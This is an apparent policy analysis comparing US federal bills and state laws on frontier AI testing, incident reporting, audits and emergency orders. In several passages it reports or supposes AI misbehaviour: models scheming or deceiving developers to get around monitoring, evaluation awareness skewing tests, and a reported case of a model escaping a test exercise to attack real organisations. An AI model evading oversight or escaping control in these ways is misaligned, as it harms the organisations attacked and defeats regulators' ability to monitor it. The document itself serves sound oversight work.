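| Sponsors | Warner and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, both Democrats | Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat |
| Models covered | Frontier developers' new models; no threshold reported | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who tests | The AI Safety Board | An Energy Department programme, with outside assessors where feasible |
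| What the developer hands over | Access to the model | On request: code, training data, model weights and design details |
| Deadline | At least 45 days before release | None, but the developer must be taking part before release |
| Must release wait for a result? | Not reported | The text does not clearly require it |
| Who can block a release? | Not reported | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
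| Penalty | Not reported | At least $1 million a day |

### The AI Safety Board bill

The bill's formal title is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). It was too new to have a number at the end of September. Besides giving the board 45 days with each new model, frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

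The board would also set enforceable technical standards and security controls. These could matter more than the 45 days, because a developer that released a model failing a standard would be breaking the law. This comes close to the binding rules Cantwell wanted and goes further than Klobuchar's call for developers to work with government experts. The standards' effect would depend on the penalties and on whether anyone could stop a release.

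The scope is also uncertain. Roll Call describes a duty on frontier developers to share "new AI models", and Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, wrote that the duty would apply to any new models. If it covered every model a frontier developer released, OpenAI would have to hold back even a small, cheap model for 45 days, and the board would have many more models to test.

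Warner may have meant something narrower. In July he had introduced another bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. Its text, from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because of the words "could be modified", a developer could not escape the law by training its model to refuse dangerous requests if someone else could undo that training. A board based at NIST would design the tests for whether a model meets the definition.

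The July bill would have had the National Security Agency do the testing. Developers would have had to register their frontier models and give the agency the model weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A company that failed to comply would have faced a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

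But the agency could not have ordered a company to fix anything. Its director would only have shared guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The firm called this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. By September, Warner had more than doubled the time for review and proposed a board that could enforce its standards. He told the Senate that the new bill was "as pared down as possible", but it was stricter than the old one on those two points.

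### Cruz's objection

On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He said he had not talked to a member of either party "that doesn't think we need to move", and warned that if Congress got safety wrong, it might never get to AI's effects on jobs or national security. Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would restrain themselves when they could raise their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also spoke for the bill, saying it could be part of an approach "that will help us maintain control".

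Cruz objected, and under the rules one objection was enough. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on the Senate draft with Thune and Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and Roll Call reported that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he called AI development an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

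His complaint about haste was reasonable, because Warner's request would have skipped the committee stage for a bill that created a regulator with power over some of the country's most valuable companies. His other complaint, that the process was closed, is harder to accept because he had spent weeks negotiating an unpublished bill with two colleagues.

Rozen's account left open whether the Senate draft would let Commerce block a model by its own order or require it to persuade a court first. Cruz's remark about judges suggests that a court would have to agree first, although it would also fit a judge reviewing the department's order afterwards. If Cruz mainly wanted a court to rule before a model was blocked, Warner could have offered an amendment that let the board test models and set standards but required it to ask a court to stop a release. That would not have satisfied Cruz on state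 laws.

Warner probably did not expect the bill to pass that day. Senators often request unanimous consent on a disputed bill to make an opponent object in public, and this request came while Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were hosting the leaders of AI companies at the White House. When a reporter asked Trump why the companies should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The commitment they signed, however, said it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law.

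Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the November election, Belmore reported. Schatz wanted senators to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session. He told Grube in an interview that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm, and that the companies building them should not be the ones to regulate them.

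### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before Cruz blocked Warner's. It applies to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the California and New York laws, it has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that downloaded a very large model and retrained it for hospitals could have the same duties as Google.

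The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect. This protects companies from an official who wants to regulate too broadly. It also means the threshold could easily go out of date, since better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* raised this problem when the senators introduced the bill.

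The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that estimates how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. They also include significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Nobody has reported that the Senate draft covers these last three harms.

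Some of these definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500. This breadth would not put chatbot companies in legal danger, because the bill attaches no penalty to an incident, but testers would have to decide which risks to spend their time on.

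On request, a developer would have to provide its code, training data, model weights and details of how it built the system. With the weights, testers could remove a model's safeguards or read its internal activity themselves, whereas CAISI depends on what each developer agrees to provide. However, the department could end up holding copies of the weights of every leading American model, which would be an exceptional target for a foreign intelligence service.

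The duty to take part also begins well before release. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary could demand materials on a model that only the company's own staff were using. This would partly meet the demand, made in the letter that ARI published, for more examination of models before internal use. But the bill would not let the department stop internal use, because its ban on deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody.

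The bill forbids deployment by a developer that is not participating in the programme or has not handed over the materials the secretary asked for. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that developers could not deploy their models until they met criteria set by the programme, but the bill contains no such criteria. A developer that had cooperated fully could still sell a model that had taught a tester to make a dangerous virus.

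How long a developer would have to wait depends on what "participate" means, which the bill does not define. On a lenient reading, a company participates by enrolling and answering requests, and could release its model the next day. This reading fits *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), in which Senator Josh Hawley's office said developers would submit product information before deployment. On a strict reading, a company that leaves halfway through a test is no longer participating, so it would have to wait until the department finished. The bill gives the department no deadline, so a slow test could then delay a model indefinitely.

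The timing in the first months is also unclear. The bill sets no starting date for the duty to participate, so the duty would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the programme might not exist for another 90 days. The definition of deployment includes providing access to a system, which could cover models already on sale. Together, these provisions could shut down every large AI service for three months. The senators presumably did not intend this, and a transition clause would fix it.

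Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update said this would be enough to stop even the largest companies from treating fines as a business expense. That seems too confident, because a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, and the minimum fine would be less than 2% of that. But the bill sets no maximum, and few companies would want to explain to customers and investors why they were openly defying a safety law.

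The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, and then update the plan every year. If testing suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would also have to develop options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization", but it would need another law to carry them out. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

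In Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger who follows security regulation called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because companies would face fines for withholding information. The blogger predicted that it would turn into active regulation, which is plausible because the Energy Department would have to send Congress a regulatory plan every year. The blogger also noted that the bill provides no new funding. The department would therefore have to take its supercomputers and nuclear weapons scientists from other work.

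### Hawley and Blumenthal's push for a vote

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Cruz chairs the committee, so he could keep this bill from advancing without objecting on the floor.

The idea has other Republican support. The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a much larger technology bill that also covers children's safety online. The draft includes an evaluation programme of the same name and would make participation mandatory.

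In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that groups of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The letter became public on September 15, a week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their companies' products might threaten humanity's existence.

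Hawley argued again in the *Washington Post* on September 29 that national security required mandatory testing before deployment. Warner also called for compulsory tests that day, but the two senators backed different bills, which would put different departments in charge of testing. A combined bill would have answered Cruz's complaint that legislation needs both parties, but it would still have faced an obstacle in the House, where Johnson had signalled that nothing would happen before a six-week recess and said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

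### When a compulsory test makes a difference

A mandatory test affects a model's release only if the developer has to wait for the result or if a bad result has consequences. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal shows how a law could require a test and still leave the release decision almost entirely to the company.

OpenAI wanted Congress to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

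Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyzed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concluded that the requirement was closer to advice than to a condition for release. She compared it to a disclosure rule combined with a well-funded government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The requirement's force would depend on CAISI's staff and tools, because the deadline would free developers from the test when CAISI was most overloaded.

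Khan acknowledged a good reason for the design, which was to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thought publicity before release and liability for severe harms afterwards could be enough for most risks. A company that ignored a published warning about fraud would lose customers and might have to compensate victims. But she considered the reliance on publicity and liability for catastrophic risks the weakest point in the design.

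The Senate draft's duty of care could make such a test more powerful even without a veto, because a developer that ignored a written warning from government scientists would struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps. Its lawyers and insurers would probably object to ignoring the warning long before any case reached court.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill imposes no duty of care and requires little public disclosure. The formal report would go to the developer and the annual plan to Congress, and neither would have to be made public, although Blumenthal said the bill would inform the public about AI's dangers. Some of the testing would be classified. The government could learn a great deal about frontier models from the programme while having little effect on the release of any particular model.

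The Safety Board bill's standards could give it a greater effect, but if they came late, the 45 days would be only a waiting period. Khan pointed out that evaluators have no agreed method for measuring loss of control, progress towards self-improving AI, or even cyber and biological dangers. Without such methods, a board could not sensibly enforce limits on these risks. The board would need help from the developers, who know the most about measurement, but Khan warned that if industry writes the benchmarks, a neutral law becomes, in effect, an industry system. She recommended that the government publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say.

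Even a strict test would miss problems that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has cautioned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful incidents, as Biometric Update noted. Warner's bill requires such reporting, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not. But defining a reportable incident could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later, according to Khan, the government still had not settled on a definition of what companies must report.

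### Six models in one 45-day window

Staff shortages can undermine mandatory testing even when the government has enough testers for an average year. Four teams that spend six weeks on each model can test 30 models a year only if the models arrive at a steady pace. But releases tend to come in clusters because companies often hurry to answer a competitor's launch.

Suppose four developers each submit a model to the board on October 1. A fifth submits one on October 8 and a sixth on October 15. The four teams start on the first four models immediately and finish on November 12, three days before the 45-day window for those models closes. No team has tested the other two models by then. The fifth can go on sale from November 22, which leaves a team ten days to test it, and the sixth from November 29, which leaves 17 days.

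A shorter test is more likely to miss dangerous behavior. Suppose a team can do five independent runs a day and the model does something dangerous in one run out of 50 on average. In a full 42-day test, the team would do 210 runs and have about a 1% chance (0.98²¹⁰) of missing the problem. If it had only ten days, it would do 50 runs, and the chance of missing the problem would rise to about 36%. What happens after an unfinished test would depend on the rule Congress chooses.

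| Rule for an unfinished test | Fifth model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release it on time | On sale November 22; 36% chance that the test misses the problem | On sale November 29; 18% chance |
| The board gets up to 30 more days | On sale December 22; 2% chance | On sale December 24; 1% chance |
| Release waits for the result | On sale December 24; 1% chance | On sale December 24; 1% chance |

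OpenAI's proposal follows the first rule. The Safety Board bill may do the same, since the reported duty is only to give access at least 45 days ahead. A strict reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the third rule. Khan suggested a time-limited extension, as in the second rule. In this example, that is nearly as safe as waiting for the result, and it still gives the developer a final date. But the extension would have to be long enough, because with ten extra days the fifth model would go on sale after less than half of a full test.

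The extension also puts the fifth developer at a disadvantage, because it submitted its model a week after the first four but could start selling it more than five weeks after them. To avoid that, companies might submit unfinished models early to get a place in the queue and keep training them during the test. The board would then be testing a different model from the one the public gets. A law could restart the 45 days after any significant change, but it would have to define "significant" so that developers could still fix a security flaw quickly. OpenAI similarly proposed clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

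Six teams could have tested all six models on time. In a year with 30 releases, each team would be busy for about 30 weeks and could spend the rest of the year rechecking models already on sale. If each team had 20 experts at $500,000 a year each, six teams would cost $60 million a year. Khan estimated that a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. That might be enough, although the remaining $40 million or so would have to cover secure computers and CAISI's other work.

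Finding 120 such experts would probably be harder than paying for them. Khan wrote that the expertise barely exists outside the frontier developers, and that faster hiring rules would not close the gap in pay. Someone who has just left OpenAI should not judge OpenAI's next model, so a board that recruited heavily from one company would have fewer people available to test that company's models. Private testers could help at busy times, but a tester paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest as a private auditor. Khan thought government testers might be quicker to organise and more independent than private ones while there are only about five frontier developers, and that a mix of the two would make sense if the number of models grew.

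Congress could also have the board screen every model for a week and save the full test for those that looked dangerous. In the October example, two of the four teams could briefly pause their tests to screen the fifth and sixth models on arrival. Each paused test would end four days after its window closed. A quick screen would miss some dangers, particularly in a model that hides them, but the board would know which model most needed an extension.

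The time needed to build this capacity is a reason for caution about preemption. Congress could displace state laws the day a bill took effect, but hiring testers and developing methods would take years. Khan warned of a period in which the state rules were gone and the federal evaluator could not yet do its job. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping the state laws in force until the board had shown it could finish its tests on time.

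## Risk reporting and mitigation duties in state law and the House FRONTIER Act

Few people outside the Senate talks know what the senators' reporting duty would contain, but California, New York and Illinois already have laws that require frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the FRONTIER Act. It would put similar duties into federal law, add licensed private inspectors and override much of the state legislation.

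### Three state laws

Only California's law is in force in December 2026. Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

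The amendment printed by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) word for word. New York's original RAISE Act was tougher, allowing penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reported. An early version also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

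| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
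| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
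| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers, so a smaller one could apparently miss the deadline for reporting an incident without being fined.

### A duty to follow one's own plan

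Each law makes a large developer write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. S.B. 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights from theft, and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

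All three laws make a developer liable if it breaks its own framework, which turns a published promise into a mitigation duty, but none sets a minimum level of safety. One developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a virus until its safeguards have withstood 100 hours of expert attack. Another might promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". Both have addressed the topic, but the second promise gives the attorney general little to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording.

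Publication has the opposite effect, because researchers and customers can compare the two documents and notice if a company weakens its own. New York also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office may require further disclosures by rule, but neither provision lets the state decide how safe a model must be.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. If its tests showed that the model could help with the virus, the developer would have to include that finding, though it could redact details to protect public safety. But the report is due only when the model is released, so officials might learn of the danger on the same day as the public. They could learn of it sooner if the company was already using the model internally, because large developers must also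 send the state a confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
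- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The injury conditions exclude many incidents. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless somebody was hurt. By the time that happened, the state would have lost its best opportunity to warn likely targets.

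The same condition would probably exclude the July incident in which Mythos 5 left AISI's test exercise and attacked real organisations. Anthropic's account describes no injuries, and the attacks fell far short of the laws' threshold for a catastrophe. A developer can still report such an event voluntarily. The narrow definition spares officials a report every time a model ignores an instruction, but escapes without injuries are warnings that a reporting system could use to prevent worse ones.

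### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, the main difference between its law and the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

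The auditor sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. It then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

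This is mostly a compliance audit. An auditor could find that the developer with the vague promise had followed it perfectly. The auditor can recommend better procedures, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework makes a dangerous model safe enough to release.

State officials also receive only the redacted report, even if they request a copy. The law exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the law does not specify how.

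### California's first year

The clearest public test of S.B. 53 came in February, a month after it took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

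OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, where it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

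Publication helped enforcement in this case by letting an outside group compare the company's promise with its conduct and accuse it of breaking a law, which would have been much harder under a purely voluntary framework. But the company had written the disputed words, so their ambiguity helped it. S.B. 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking the framework. A court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI had sincerely believed its own.

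Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. The office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not say whether it would investigate. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office would need such people to judge a dispute about autonomy thresholds. Even then, a $1 million penalty might not deter a large developer.

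Whether developers report incidents properly is harder to judge, because their reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual summaries until January 1, 2027, and those will be anonymised and aggregated. With only one accusation and no official incident count, there is too little evidence to tell whether the law has made developers more careful.

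### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' basic structure but sorts developers into tiers by size. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
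| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Follow a published framework; get an annual compliance audit; report internal-use risks; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

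The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws do not, such as one that had spent $3 billion on models but earned only $100 million. But a laboratory with no product or revenue would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and set minimum requirements for frameworks. The official could use that power to replace the developer's promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" with an enforceable requirement. The official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

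Accounts of an Obernolte–Trahan bill with a three-year limit on preemption and a budget for CAISI probably refer to an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, because the FRONTIER Act contains neither.

### Federal incident and risk reports

The bill removes the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

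| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | Not a reportable incident | Report within 72 hours |
| A model escapes a test and attacks a company's servers, without injuries | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it counts as loss of control, which the bill does not define |
| Tests before release show that a model can help a novice make a virus | Summarise the result at release | Publish the result at release |

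The last row shows a serious weakness in both systems, because a dangerous finding does not in itself count as an incident. Large developers would also have to send the under secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A virus finding might appear in that summary before release if staff were already using the model, but the bill sets no fixed deadline for reporting the finding.

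A violation of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The penalty would also cover the lowest tier, closing the gap for smaller developers. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

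### How independent verification would work

An independent verification organisation would be a private body licensed by the under secretary. To get a licence, it would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its methods, benchmarks and staff qualifications. A very large developer would choose and pay one of these organisations to continuously assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and mitigations were adequate.

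The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The developer could impose confidentiality rules and security precautions only if it tailored them narrowly to protect business secrets, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access. At least every six months, the verifier would send its reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate a softer version before the government saw it.

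Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that a developer's safeguards against virus requests are too weak. The developer has until March 15 to describe how it has responded or plans to respond. The verifier then has up to a week to judge whether the response is enough. By March 31 the developer must send the under secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

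This sequence does not clearly oblige the developer to adopt the recommended fix. The under secretary has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those rules required the fix, a developer that disagreed with its verifier would face bad publicity and perhaps an attorney general's attention, but not an automatic ban.

A verifier would have reason to be strict, because the under secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate mitigation, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might attract firms that otherwise could not get insurance, but it would leave the risk of losing the licence as almost the only check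 on a careless verifier.

### Verification compared with government testing

A verifier examines the company that makes a model, so it could find management failures that a government test of the model would not reveal. In a test before release, scientists might spend six weeks trying to get the model to help with a virus. A verifier would check whether the developer had looked for that danger itself, whether managers acted on what staff found, and whether a thief could copy the version without safeguards.

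Verification also continues after release. If someone posted a prompt online that defeated the virus safeguards in five minutes, a government scientist who had finished testing the model two months earlier might not know about it, but the verifier might conclude that its earlier approval no longer held. The verifier would then have a week to send a new report to the developer and the under secretary. If it decided the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

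A verifier could also use company records of a model's real use to check whether evaluation awareness had distorted its test results. The bill grants access to whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment, which seems broad enough to cover these records.

A model can go on sale before a verifier has approved it. AI can also change a lot in the six months between reports, though the under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model. Private firms would struggle to judge nuclear weapons risks without classified information. The bill lets them subcontract specialised work but does not guarantee them help from government scientists.

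Verification and government testing therefore work better together. The Senate bills that require government tests would give officials direct evidence of what a model can do, and verification could establish whether the developer keeps the model's dangers under control.

### When mitigation is good enough

The verifier would measure the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In simplified form, a model passes if

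V > P × L,

where V is the value of its anticipated benefits, P is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

The FRONTIER Act's test resembles Learned Hand's negligence formula but can require much less of developers. Hand's formula weighs each precaution separately, so it would require a $20 million filter that prevented an expected loss of $100 million. Under the Act's test, a model with $5 billion in anticipated benefits would pass without the filter, and would keep passing until the probability of an epidemic causing $1 trillion in losses reached one in 200.

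The test therefore gives the makers of very useful models more room to be careless. Congress could fix this by also requiring any precaution whose cost was small compared with the harm it would prevent. The under secretary might be able to require some of these precautions through the minimum requirements for frameworks. Someone would still have to estimate the benefits and put a value on lives, and the bill provides no method for either.

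### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

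A developer could ask for a hearing before the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. The developer could not go to court until the secretary had issued a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Its model could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order.

Developers would benefit in return, because the section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls like those imposed in June would be unenforceable if they were based on that risk, but the government might still use them for another stated reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military.

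### Trade secrets and cost

The industry worries about secrets because an auditor or verifier may see a developer's training methods, unreleased products and security weaknesses. If a market had five developers and only two qualified verifiers, the same few people would also see rivals' secrets. In Illinois, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency, the Daily Herald reported. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, added protections for proprietary information and postponed the start until 2028.

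Illinois's final law lets developers forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on company premises. The FRONTIER Act allows the same restrictions on auditors, as well as redactions in published reports to protect trade secrets and security. Officials who think a verifier's report is too heavily redacted can ask the under secretary to review it. Auditors will still remember what they have read, but developers already accept a similar risk whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor.

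The bill's high thresholds weaken the objection that verification would cost too much. A company enters the top tier after spending at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even if verification cost $20 million a year, it would add only about 0.6% to that spending. The cost would matter more to a company just inside the middle tier, where a $5 million audit would add 1.5%. Staff time might be harder to replace than money, since the engineers who could answer a verifier's questions are often also fixing the safeguards.

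Companies also object to complying with several laws at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called the new Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork". But the three frontier safety laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine thought the laws had already created a national standard in practice.

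The states had also prepared for a federal law. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act if the federal law also required comparable audits. Congress could therefore spare companies most of the duplicate paperwork without taking away the states' power to regulate.

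### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would go further and bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. Their preemption is less certain than the summary suggests, because a court might decide that the word "new" protects duties that existed before the federal law.

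States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they concern employees' right to disclose information, not developers' duty to do so. The House bill has no whistleblower protections of its own. A state might also be able to impose a duty of care on developers, since that is not among the three listed areas. The Senate draft's preemption, by contrast, reportedly covers state laws on particular risks.

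The FRONTIER Act is stronger than existing state laws on most points. It defines incidents more broadly, sets larger penalties and minimum requirements for frameworks, and would extend annual audits to every state. It also lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue over violations, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. Critics of preemption, including the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, fear that weak federal rules would replace stronger state ones.

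The federal bill is weaker than California's S.B. 53 in a few places. S.B. 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill penalises falsehoods only in particular documents, such as knowing falsehoods in transparency reports and material misrepresentations in the reports that very large developers send the under secretary after an assessment, so it would not cover a misleading claim in a press interview. Its list of framework topics also omits California's separate items on applying mitigations and managing risks from internal use, although the bill mentions both subjects elsewhere and the under secretary could add them to the list.

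The greater loss might be the states' ability to improve on one another's laws. California gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York shortened that to 72 hours, and Illinois added the audit that California and New York had dropped. CSIS described the states as test beds whose experience should inform federal law. At the Illinois signing, Governor Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. His argument for state action would be much weaker if Congress passed and enforced a law like this one.

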